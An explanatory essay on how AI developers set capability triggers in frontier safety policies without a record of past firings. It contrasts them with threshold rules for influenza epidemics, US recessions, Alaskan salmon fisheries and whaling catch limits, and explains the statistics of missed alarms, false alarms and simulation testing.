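# Setting AI capability triggers without a history of past firings

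## Capability triggers and the track record they lack

A capability trigger is a rule an AI developer sets in advance to take a stated action, such as tightening security or holding back a release, once tests show that a model has reached a stated level of some dangerous ability. Since 2023, most "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have published such rules. The rules mainly cover help with chemical and biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The companies chose their trigger levels with almost no record of such rules being triggered, so they could not look back over past alarms and adjust, as the keepers of older warning rules do.

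### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a campsite floods when the river beside it reaches four metres at the bridge gauge, and the warden's rule is to clear the site when the gauge reads three metres. The rule is a trigger made up of an indicator (the river's depth), a threshold (three metres) and an action (clearing the site).

A firing is an occasion when the warden judges that the river has reached three metres. If the water reaches the tents before the warden gives the order, that is a miss. If the campers leave and the river peaks at 3.1 metres and then falls, that is a false alarm. Lead time is the time between the firing and the water's arrival at the tents, and it has to be longer than the campers take to pack. The safety buffer is the metre between the threshold and the tents, which allows for slow campers and an inaccurate gauge.

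The gauge can also read too low. If silt clogs it, it might show 2.5 metres when the river stands at 3.5, and the warden would see no reason to move anyone. Tests of AI models can have the same kind of error, which testers call under-elicitation. The test shows less than the model can do because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Calibration means setting or correcting the threshold so that both kinds of error stay acceptable. For the warden, this mostly takes patience. If the campers have left fifteen times in twenty years and the water came up to the tents once, the warden has good reason to try a threshold of 3.2 metres.

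### If-then commitments

AI capability triggers usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the general formula in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or development until they are. Such a commitment needs a threshold (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire"), an evaluation of how close a model is to it, and safeguards that match the danger.

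Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

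Capability triggers are appealing largely because the commitments attached to them are conditional. People who expect dangerous models within a year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, since the second group expects having to do little more than some testing. Companies can also estimate when their models will reach the trigger and plan to have safeguards ready by then.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described its aim as dealing with risks "that are not present at the time the policy is written". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. Its first threshold is "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain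 chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to use them.

Anthropic lists the safeguards it will maintain or improve for this threshold. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers; exemptions from screening for trusted users only; teams and paid outsiders who look for ways around the defences; and security controls. Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, which requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

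Other companies have written similar sentences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All but NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver used capability thresholds. Companies are still using and revising these policies. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

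Laws have begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. Signatories must therefore always have at least one threshold that none of their models has ever crossed, so they have never been able to use those models to check whether it is set in the right place.

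### From a sentence to a test

These thresholds are written descriptions, not numbers like three metres, so someone has to decide what evidence would show that a given model meets them. The companies also use different baselines for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the wording that METR collected, is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Anthropic, as of mid-2025, used a baseline fixed in 2023.

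Karnofsky lists the possible tests from most to least realistic. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no special training some basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory can approximate it by having volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, but these trials are slow and expensive. A human expert can also play the part of a future model over a chat link, which shows where advice matters most. The most common and cheapest tests are sets of biology and chemistry questions that are deliberately easier than the real task.

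If a model fails an easy test, it is probably far from the threshold, but a pass shows little. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that it was high. The company had found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and in doubtful cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Firing an AI trigger is therefore a judgement, and a company may make it without finding that the model has the dangerous ability.

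Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities. A model that looks incapable may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools. A false alarm can occur when a model that looks capable is only repeating answers to similar tasks in its training data. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

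Karnofsky advises acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is relatively near, without waiting until the model has clearly reached it. Anthropic's first policy set this safety buffer at a sixfold margin of scale between the tests and the danger. In the same review, the company conceded that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, that its techniques could not give confident predictions of it, and that it had relied on rough estimates. Anthropic could not measure this buffer reliably, whereas the warden can see on a measuring post that a metre separates the threshold from the tents.

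### Four ways to draw the line

Developers could have chosen a different indicator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, compares four types in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Compute thresholds are based on how much computation a developer used to train the model. They are easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, so the Forum regards them as a first filter at best. Risk thresholds limit the estimated probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Capability thresholds specify an ability that would pose unacceptable risk without countermeasures. Outcome-based thresholds, which Meta uses, depend on whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario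 leading to a specified disaster.

Risk thresholds relate most directly to what people care about. The Forum wrote that these thresholds are much harder to set for AI than for aircraft because of "the lack of historical data", the possibility of unprecedented kinds of failure, and the difficulty of modelling how people and technology interact. It called capability thresholds "an effective compromise", since a developer can measure what a model can do more easily than it can estimate the probability of harm.

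The compromise makes measurement easier but does not supply the missing data. A company that writes "significantly help" into its policy must still decide how much help is too much, and that decision depends on how likely it believes harm becomes at that level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that developers should state the risk they will tolerate and derive their thresholds from it. They scored the twelve published policies, and every company got less than 25 per cent on defining such a tolerance.

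The Frontier Model Forum's later paper, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes a second threshold that applies after the first. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer assesses it more closely, then asks whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum says this design avoids both spending on safeguards too early and adding protection too late, but it can do so only if the first threshold is set at roughly the right level.

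### Why experience cannot correct the threshold

Fishery managers, economists who date recessions and health agencies that declare influenza seasons use thresholds that are crossed repeatedly over decades, and they can adjust a threshold when the record shows too many misses or false alarms. The warden's river also crosses its threshold repeatedly, because it falls after every flood. AI ability does not fall back in this way. Once a developer has built a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, its later models will almost certainly be able to do so too, so the trigger for that ability has nothing further to detect. Other developers will reach the same threshold later, which will add a few more firings, but with similar models and tests.

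Even a single failure may also be unacceptable. These policies cover risks whose effects, in the Forum's words, "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered", typically without adequate warning signs. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with older high-risk industries, which developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Irreversible or global harm removes the chance to learn from a failure and adjust the threshold.

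The remaining obstacle is that even plenty of firings would not show whether the safeguards were needed. When a warden clears a campsite because the river has reached three metres, the river carries on as before, and by evening everyone knows whether leaving was necessary. If the warden instead opens a sluice upstream and diverts the water, the tents stay dry, but nothing at the campsite can show whether they would have flooded otherwise. AI safeguards act on the danger itself, as the sluice does, so after a developer applies them, nobody sees what the unprotected model would have led to.

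A hypothetical example shows how little a quiet period reveals when safeguards are in place. Suppose an unprotected model at the threshold has a 10 per cent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and safeguards remove nine-tenths of that chance. The probability of a year without catastrophe is then 99 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the model were harmless. It would take about 300 quiet years in a row for the evidence to favour "harmless" by twenty to one. Without safeguards it would take 29, which is still far longer than any AI model stays in use.

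When a capability trigger fires unnecessarily, the result looks exactly like a success, because no disaster follows in either case. A trigger that fails to fire when it should becomes apparent through the disaster that follows. A developer that waited for experience to correct its threshold would therefore be waiting for the error it most needs to avoid.

If one company releases a model without safeguards, others can partly get round this problem by watching what happens and using it as the missing comparison. The Forum reports that Google's framework allows for this kind of inference. Google may adjust its security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". On the figures above, a year or two without severe harm would be weak support for such an inference. The Forum also warns of "risk creep",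 in which many models each add a little risk and together add a great deal.

People who must act before a track record exists face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, because moving too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed. Most companies and legislators have not waited for a record. They and their advisers instead use evidence from simulations that test a rule on an artificial world, near misses (events that would have caused serious harm if something else had gone wrong), and precursor capabilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They also use expert forecasts combined with step-by-step models of how harm would occur, and the few threshold crossings that developers have declared so far.

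## How thresholds are tuned when they fire many times

Influenza returns to Europe every winter, and salmon return to Alaska every summer. American recessions are much rarer, but unemployment statistics go back far enough to cover several. The people who maintain warning rules for these events could base part of each threshold on past data, but they had to use their own judgment for the rest.

### Influenza: a threshold from past winters

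Some people see a doctor with a cough and a fever in any autumn week, so a health agency has to judge when an epidemic has begun. Announcing one sets off vaccination drives and wider use of antiviral drugs. The usual indicator is the weekly number of people per 100,000 who consult a doctor for influenza-like illness.

The Moving Epidemic Method sets a threshold for that number using a country's past seasons. Vega, Lozano and colleagues (2012), in *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, applied it to 19 countries and regions with between five and fifteen seasons of data each. They first decide which weeks of each past season belonged to the epidemic. For each length, starting from one week, they find the stretch of consecutive weeks with the largest share of the season's consultations. This share climbs steeply at first and then flattens as the stretch gets longer. They stop when one more week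 would add less than a fixed amount, between 2 and 4 per cent depending on the country. They count the weeks in that stretch as the epidemic and the weeks before it as background.

The method uses only the busiest background weeks: three from each season if there are ten seasons, or two if there are fifteen, which gives about thirty values. The threshold is the mean of these values plus 1.645 times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. If the values follow a bell curve, one in twenty of these busy weeks will exceed the threshold. For example, a mean of 50 consultations and a standard deviation of 12 give a threshold of about 70. The threshold was 71 in Castilla y León, the Spanish region where the method originated. It was 25 in Ireland and Portugal and 168 in Romania, because the countries' reporting systems differ so much.

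Vega and colleagues tested these thresholds by leaving out one season at a time, computing the threshold from the others, and checking it against the season left out. Across all countries, 71.8 per cent of epidemic weeks were above the threshold (its sensitivity) and 95.5 per cent of ordinary weeks were below it (its specificity). In Belgium the figures were 94.6 and 98.7 per cent. In Norway only 59.6 per cent of epidemic weeks were above the threshold, and the median gap between the alert and the start of the epidemic was four and a half weeks, compared with one week across all countries.

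These percentages are calculated over weeks, not epidemics, so alerts that come a week or two late are enough to produce a sensitivity of 72 per cent, even if no epidemic goes unnoticed. The scores also depend on which weeks the same method classifies as epidemic in hindsight, and there is no independent record to check that classification against.

Vega and colleagues deliberately accepted the lower sensitivity. They hold that specificity matters more for influenza because an announcement triggers so many other actions. This is reasonable when a miss means a week's delay, but an AI developer watching for a model that could help someone build a weapon would want to prioritize sensitivity.

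Other countries have used the method to check levels they already had. Tunisia had used a threshold of 10 per cent for influenza-like illness. *Applying the moving epidemic method to determine influenza epidemic and intensity thresholds*, which covered the seasons from 2009 to 2018, calculated a threshold of 6.25 per cent but described its specificity as low. The threshold performed better without the season of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye* likewise left out the two seasons that COVID-19 had disrupted and used the other ten between 2013 and 2025.

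The European results for 2009–10 show why analysts leave unusual seasons out. Vega and colleagues recorded thirteen weeks of false alerts in Norway that season and eleven in Israel, but in both countries those weeks were the first of two waves. The method allows for only one epidemic per season, so it classed the first wave as background and counted the alerts during it as false. Leaving such seasons out gives a better threshold for ordinary winters, but the threshold then reflects nothing from the seasons that differed most from the rest.

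### Recessions: a rule with a handful of episodes

A committee of economists dates American recessions, often many months after they begin. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, wanted a signal that could start automatic government payments early in a recession.

Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a monthly series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, signals the start of a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest such average from the previous twelve months. If that low was 3.6 per cent, the threshold is 4.1 per cent. Averaging smooths out single odd months, and comparing with a recent low lets the same rule work whether unemployment is normally 4 per cent or 7 per cent.

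According to *Dashboard Charts*, a website that plots the series, crossing the threshold has coincided with the early months of every US recession since 1970. Seven recessions began between then and 2020, but Sahm published the rule in 2019, when six of them were already in the data, and 0.50 was a level that fit them. Only the 2020 pandemic recession tested the rule afterwards, and that test was easy because unemployment rose from under 4 per cent to more than 14 per cent in two months.

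The next firing was a false alarm. In August 2024, when the July figures came out, the indicator passed 0.50 and ended a record that DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* calls "historically flawless". The economy kept growing for the rest of the year, and the indicator fell back below the threshold. Part of the rise in unemployment came from people new to the labour force, many of them immigrants, who counted as unemployed while they looked for work. In past recessions, layoffs had accounted for more of the rise.

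One way to correct the rule is to raise the threshold to 0.60, which the indicator did not reach in 2024. But that would delay every true alert, and one false alarm is weak evidence that the delay is worthwhile. Another option is to keep the current threshold and also check whether newly unemployed people have lost jobs or are looking for their first. The rule has fired twice since 2019, once correctly and once wrongly, which is too few times to tell which change is better.

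The US statistical office revises its seasonal adjustments each January, so Sahm publishes a second series, the *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which uses only the numbers available in each month. A threshold tuned on revised figures may look better than it would have been in use, because those figures weren't available at the time.

### Salmon: correction every few seasons

In the Nushagak District of Bristol Bay, Alaska, fishing boats net plentiful sockeye salmon. Scarce king salmon swim up the same river at about the same time, in greater numbers early in the season, and die in the same nets. State managers therefore hold the boats back at first. Here the trigger opens the fishery, so more king salmon die if it fires too early, and the crews catch fewer sockeye if it fires too late.

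Before 2023, the rule allowed fishing once 100,000 sockeye had passed a counting tower on the Wood River. *Nushagak River Chinook Salmon Stock Status, 2023–2025* (Sands, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes the stricter plan that the Alaska Board of Fisheries adopted after king (Chinook) salmon repeatedly fell short of their targets. Boats may now start once managers project a much larger number of sockeye past the tower or past a sonar station on the Nushagak River, and from 28 June regardless of the projections.

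In 2023 the Wood River trigger was 800,000 fish. The fishery opened on 25 June, two or three days later than under the old rule, after 52 per cent of the king run and 6 per cent of the sockeye run had passed. In 2024 it opened on 26 June, five days later than the old rule would have allowed, after 56 per cent of the kings and 8 per cent of the sockeye had passed.

The managers can make this comparison every year because they can still work out when the old rule would have fired. Tim Sands, the biologist who manages the district, told the local public radio station KDLG that over 10,000 kings had escaped upstream during the extra days of 2023 (*For a second year, sockeye season will open later*, 2024). He could not say how many sockeye the crews had lost.

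Even with the delay, the 2025 count of kings was 34,322, below the state's goal of at least 55,000 reaching the spawning grounds each year, according to KDLG's *New king salmon harvest regulations for commercial fishery start July 12* (2026). Runs have declined all along the coast, which Sands takes as a sign of trouble in the ocean, so a low count is poor evidence that the trigger is set wrong. Managers can judge the trigger better by the number of kings that pass before the nets go in, which it affects directly.

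In January 2026 the Board raised the triggers from 6 to 8 per cent of the forecast sockeye run for the Nushagak River, and from 10 to 12 per cent for the Wood River. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Bristol Bay 2026 Commercial Salmon Fishing Outlook* (2026) put the new levels at 911,000 and 793,000 fish on the 2026 forecast, compared with about 683,000 and 661,000 under the old percentages. Officials filed the regulations too late for the start of the season, so the correction will first apply in 2027, the plan's fifth summer.

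A trigger set as a percentage of a forecast will be off by the same proportion as the forecast. The department's forecasts for the Wood River have been 22 per cent too low on average since 2006, according to its *2026 Bristol Bay Sockeye Salmon Forecast* (2025). With an error of that size, a trigger set at 12 per cent of the forecast equals about 9 per cent of the fish that actually arrive. Twenty years of forecasts are enough to reveal a bias like this and allow for it.

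The state also keeps an older set of thresholds, the escapement goals. Escapement is the number of salmon that get past the nets to spawn, and managers try to keep it within a set range for each river. *Review of Salmon Escapement Goals in Bristol Bay, Alaska, 2025* (Erickson, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest of the department's reviews, which take place every three years. The data for the main sockeye rivers cover 53 complete generations, with the number of spawners in each year from 1963 to 2015 and the number of their offspring that came back.

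They fit a curve to these numbers, R = αSe^(−βS), where S is the number of spawners and R is the number of returning offspring. α is the number of offspring per spawner when fish are few, and β is how strongly crowding reduces that number. R − S is the surplus that crews can catch without shrinking the stock, and the best S maximizes this surplus. For the Igushik River, the best S according to the curve is 365,000 fish, and the goal is 150,000 to 400,000.

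The department has revised most of the goals. In 2015, for example, it raised the upper end for the Wood River from 1.5 million to 1.8 million. That revision drew on an economic analysis as well as the curve, and the department accepted goals that would bring the most valuable catch, even though they would not bring the largest.

Thresholds can also change when the measuring instruments do. The department raised its goal for coho salmon in the Nushagak from 50,000 to 100,000 fish to 60,000 to 120,000 to account for the difference between its old sonar and a newer model. Similarly, when an AI developer improves its elicitation, a threshold set with the old tests no longer marks the same level of capability.

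### What a clean record proves

Suppose a rule misses each danger with a fixed probability m, independently of the others. It then catches n dangers in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. Even a bad rule can do this by luck when n is small, so we want the largest m for which the run is still plausible. If we call a run implausible when its chance is below 5 per cent, that m solves (1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate.

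| Dangers in a row, each met by a timely firing | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

Seven US recessions began between 1970 and 2020. Even if Sahm had fixed the 0.50 threshold before any of them, the record would still be compatible with a rule that misses one recession in three. After a single success, a rule that fails nineteen times in twenty is still barely plausible. The same calculation applies to false alarms, where n is the number of firings and none of them was false.

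Influenza analysts can gather enough seasons sooner by pooling data from several countries. The data sets that Vega and colleagues used hold 174 seasons, with no more than fifteen from any one country. Pooling works as long as the method behaves similarly in each country, and the gap between Belgium and Norway is a reason for some caution. AI developers could pool their firings too, but their models and tests are so alike that one firing from each of ten companies would provide much less evidence than ten independent firings.

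### How the costs move the line

A low miss rate does not justify an unlimited number of false alarms. When Erickson and colleagues set minimum goals for stocks that fishing crews catch only incidentally, they estimate both the risk of acting unnecessarily and the risk of failing to act when action was warranted. Decision theory has a simple rule for trading one risk against the other.

Let p be the probability, given the current reading of the indicator, that the danger is near. Let C_F be the loss from a false alarm, and C_M the extra loss from meeting the danger unprepared. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_F, because it is a mistake only if the danger is not near. Holding back has an expected loss of p × C_M. Firing therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C_F/(C_F + C_M).

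If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the trigger should fire once danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the trigger should fire when the probability of danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the protective action would avert only half the harm, C_M, the avoidable harm from a miss, is halved and the threshold rises to about 0.2 per cent.

Repeated episodes mainly help with estimating p, which requires having seen how often an epidemic followed a week with 71 consultations per 100,000, or how often a recession followed a half-point rise in unemployment. Setting the costs takes judgement, even when some of them can be measured. Sands could count the king salmon that got through but not the sockeye that the crews gave up, and even with both counts the Board would have had to judge how many sockeye a king is worth. The 95 per cent level in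 the influenza method is also a choice. Vega and colleagues picked settings that had given reliable results in their experience, and they invite countries to adjust them.

When the costs are very unequal, experience helps less even in estimating p. Showing that danger follows a certain reading less than 0.1 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 such readings in a row with no danger after any of them. A run of 174, the number of seasons in the European influenza data, would only lower the upper bound to 1.7 per cent.

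False alarms are also not a sign of a bad threshold when a trigger is meant to fire at a very low probability of harm. If a trigger rightly fires at 0.1 per cent, 999 in 1,000 alarms at that level will be false, so fifty false alarms in a row would be no reason to raise the threshold. Fisheries and health agencies usually raise a threshold after far fewer than fifty, and they may well be right to, given how much harm their false alarms and missed events do. A company that did the same for a catastrophic risk would be contradicting its own estimate of how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm, probably without noticing.

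### Where repetition stops helping

Tuning a threshold on past episodes assumes that the next one will resemble them. Vega and colleagues leave open how many seasons the influenza method should use. Using more than ten might make the threshold more accurate, but consultation rates have been falling in several countries, so older seasons pull the threshold away from current conditions. In the Nushagak, record sockeye runs have made it harder for the sonar to pick out king salmon, so the same count may no longer represent the same number of fish. The Sahm rule's 2024 firing also fits this pattern, because the labour market had changed in a way that had no precedent in earlier recessions.

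Acting on a threshold also changes the data that could correct it. Bristol Bay's managers try to keep the number of spawners in each river within a goal range, and the better they succeed, the less they learn about what would happen outside it. For the Wood River, data on spawning years up to 2012 gave an estimate of 1.6 million for the best number of spawners, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.3 million. Adding three more years raised the estimate to 2.0 million and widened the range to 1.3 to 4.4 million. Erickson and colleagues judged the results for this river and three others unreliable, because past spawner numbers covered too narrow a range or because the curve fitted the data poorly.

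Spawning runs above the middle of the Wood River goal have produced an average surplus of 4.7 million fish, against 2.4 million for runs below it, so a higher goal might well bring larger catches. The reviewers left the goal alone because they considered it clearly sustainable. Testing a higher goal would mean letting far more fish through for several years, and the crews would catch less during the test.

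The Sahm rule was designed to trigger automatic payments to households early in a recession. If governments used it that way, prompt payments might prevent some recessions. Those firings would then be counted as false alarms, because the NBER committee that dates recessions would have none to record.

### Samples of one or fewer

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events, when "history is not generous with experience". One approach is to learn more from the event itself, by recording more of its details and having several people with different interests interpret it. The other approaches supplement the event with others that did not happen.

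A near-history is something that almost occurred, such as two aircraft narrowly avoiding a collision. Airlines have few collisions and many close calls, so safety analysts enlarge their sample by using close calls to estimate accident rates. A hypothetical history goes further from the record. The organisation treats what happened as one draw from everything that could have happened, and uses what it knows of the causes to work out other draws. Fishery scientists do something similar when they test a harvest rule on thousands of simulated fish stocks before anyone uses it.

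March, Sproull and Tamuz are cautious about learning from both near misses and hypothetical histories. A near collision is evidence of danger, because the aircraft came so close, and evidence of safety, because the pilots avoided the crash. Either lesson fits the event, and an organisation may draw the one it finds more comfortable. Hypothetical histories depend on the beliefs of the people who construct them, who are unlikely to imagine a kind of failure that those beliefs leave out.

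Colleagues who share an interpretation of a rare event can act on it together, but the interpretation may be wrong, and the next event that could correct it may be years away. The three authors do not guarantee that any of these methods will produce valid knowledge, or that an organisation that uses them will perform better or survive.

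## Testing a rule by simulation before it is used

Fishery scientists routinely test rules on hypothetical histories, a method they call management strategy evaluation. They model a fish stock on a computer, apply a proposed catch rule to it over simulated decades, and repeat this many times, varying chance events and the assumptions about how the fish live. South African scientists were the first to choose a working rule this way, for anchovy. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues describe in *Management strategy evaluation* how the method spread from there to lobster, tuna, sardines and whales.

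Simulation is most useful where a rule's effects take a long time to appear. Bowhead whales can live for more than 100 years, so a hunting rule that allowed slightly too many kills could do harm for decades before anyone noticed.

### One rule through one simulated year

A harvest control rule is a formula that turns an estimate of a fish stock into an allowed catch. From 1998 to 2012, the rule for Pacific sardine off the United States was

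catch = (B − 150,000) × F × 0.87

where B is the estimated weight, in tonnes, of all sardines at least a year old. F is a fraction between 5 and 15 per cent that depends on sea temperature, and 0.87 is the average share of the stock in American waters. The catch could never exceed 200,000 tonnes. If the estimate is 150,000 tonnes or less, nobody may fish, so the formula has a trigger inside it.

Analysts test more than the decision rule. In *Assessing the precautionary nature of fishery management strategies*, Kirkwood and Smith define a strategy as the data, the method of analysing them and the decision rule together. A rule that looks cautious can still be dangerous if the survey behind it is poor.

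To test a strategy, analysts need a stock whose true size they know, so they simulate one. Their equations, called the operating model, describe how the fish breed, grow and die, how the boats catch them, and how the survey counts them. The analysts fit the model to the real stock's history so that the simulated fish vary about as much as the real ones have.

Suppose the operating model contains 400,000 tonnes of sardine at the start of a simulated year. The computer applies the rule to a simulated survey estimate instead of the true figure. The estimate has the kind of error found in real surveys, and this time it is 30 per cent too high, at 520,000 tonnes. With F at 10 per cent, the rule allows a catch of 32,190 tonnes, whereas the true figure would have given 21,750. The difference comes from observation error. The fleet then exceeds its limit by a tenth, which is implementation error,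 and lands about 35,400 tonnes. The computer subtracts the catch and natural deaths from the true stock, adds a random number of young fish, and starts the next year.

The same 30 per cent error matters more near the threshold. If the true stock is 140,000 tonnes, the estimate is 182,000 and the fishery stays open when it should close. This miss is small because the allowed catch rises gradually from zero at the threshold, so the boats get only 2,784 tonnes. A rule that allowed the full 10 per cent as soon as the estimate passed 150,000 would have given them about 15,800.

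### The feedback loop

The next simulated survey reflects the effects of this year's catch, and the rule responds to that survey. Punt and colleagues regard this feedback as the feature that separates the method from an ordinary risk projection, in which analysts fix a catch, say 50,000 tonnes a year, and run the stock forward to see how often it collapses. Such a projection overstates the risk, because managers would not keep taking 50,000 tonnes from a stock that their surveys showed to be vanishing.

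A projection also cannot show whether the monitoring is good enough, because nothing in it depends on the monitoring. When the simulation includes the feedback loop, analysts can halve the number of surveys, or make them less accurate, and see how much more often the stock falls too low.

The loop also shows the harm done by reacting slowly. Many fisheries limit how far the catch can change from one year to the next, because crews and factories need stability. Kirkwood and Smith warn that such limits may stop managers from reacting in time when a stock declines. If a rule can cut the catch by no more than 10 per cent a year, halving it takes at least seven years.

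### Deciding what to measure and what to doubt

"Avoid overfishing" has to be expressed as a number before a computer can score it. Punt and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the chance of the stock falling below 20 per cent of its unfished size should not exceed 5 per cent in any year. The wording matters because a 5 per cent chance each year, if the years are independent, amounts to a 64 per cent chance of falling below that size at least once in 20 years.

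Objectives also conflict. When the International Whaling Commission designed a rule for the bowhead hunt off Alaska and Russia, it wanted both to meet the needs of native communities and to let the whales recover. Its scientists measured the first aim by the share of the hunters' stated need that a rule would satisfy over 100 years, and the second by the size of the whale population at the end.

The analysts then list what they might be wrong about. Punt and colleagues group the possibilities under five headings: random variation in nature, badly estimated quantities, the wrong equations, errors in the stock estimates that the rule uses, and people not following the rule. The last of these has sometimes outweighed all the others. The analysts turn each possibility into a trial, a version of the operating model with that assumption changed.

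Analysts sort the trials into two sets. Reference trials cover the assumptions analysts find most plausible, and analysts choose between rules mainly on the results. Robustness trials cover unlikely but possible conditions, and analysts use them to check that the favoured rule does not break down. The whaling commission's scientists have ranked the plausibility of each assumption as high, medium or low. Each trial gets the lowest rank among its assumptions, and the scientists ignore trials ranked low. Punt and colleagues report that these ranks nearly always come from expert judgement.

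Analysts test every candidate rule on the same trials with the same random numbers, so that no rule does better just by luck. They also run a version of each rule that uses the true stock, which shows the most that better data could achieve. They can immediately drop any rule that does badly even with perfect data.

Managers choose a rule after seeing the simulation results, because someone has to decide how much catch to give up for more safety. Punt and colleagues know of no case where a formula made that choice. For the bowheads, several teams competed to design the best rule, and the commission adopted the average of the top two.

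Simulation only partly solves the problem of small samples described in the previous section. The sardine analysts ran 10,000 simulations for each trial. If a stock never collapsed in 10,000 runs, the highest plausible chance of collapse would be 0.03 per cent. With the 100 runs that the bowhead analysts used, it would be 3 per cent. These bounds account only for chance variation within the simulated sea, and more runs would not show whether the real sea works the same way.

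### A rule for whaling during a ban on whaling

The closest case to a trigger that has never fired is a catch rule that scientists designed while commercial whaling was suspended. According to *Whither Whaling?*, a journal editorial, the whaling commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. One stated reason, according to Hammond and Donovan, was that scientists knew too little to calculate safe limits with the methods they had. The commission asked its Scientific Committee for a better method, which took eight years to develop.

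The committee tested several procedures on simulated whale populations. In 1991 it chose one by a scientist named Cooke, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. The core of Cooke's procedure, the catch limit algorithm, needs only past catches and occasional estimates of the number of whales.

Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, explain how it works. The algorithm contains a simple model of a whale population with three unknowns: how fast the whales breed (μ), how large the population is compared with its original size (D), and how far the surveys are off. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. Otherwise, it is

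L = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

where P is the current number of whales. With 10,000 whales at 70 per cent of their original number and μ at 0.02, L is 96 whales.

Nobody knows μ or D exactly, so the algorithm calculates L for the range of values that fit the data and weights each result by how well its values fit. The catch limit is a chosen percentile of the results, and a lower percentile gives a smaller catch. The designers also made the algorithm treat every survey as four times less precise than it is, so one surprising count moves the limit only a little.

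Kirkwood and Smith call the 54 per cent threshold "essentially arbitrary". Scientists used simulation only after it was set, to check that whalers would seldom go on catching whales when the true population was below the threshold but the estimate was above it.

The trials simulated severe conditions. Each began with 30 years of past catches, which left the whales at 99, 60 or 30 per cent of the number the ocean could support (its carrying capacity), and in one trial at 5 per cent. The whales could sustain a yearly catch of either 1 or 4 per cent of the population. In some trials, surveys overestimated the number of whales by 50 per cent, or whalers had reported only half their past catches. In others, a disaster halved the population every 50 years on average, or the carrying capacity fell by half over a century.

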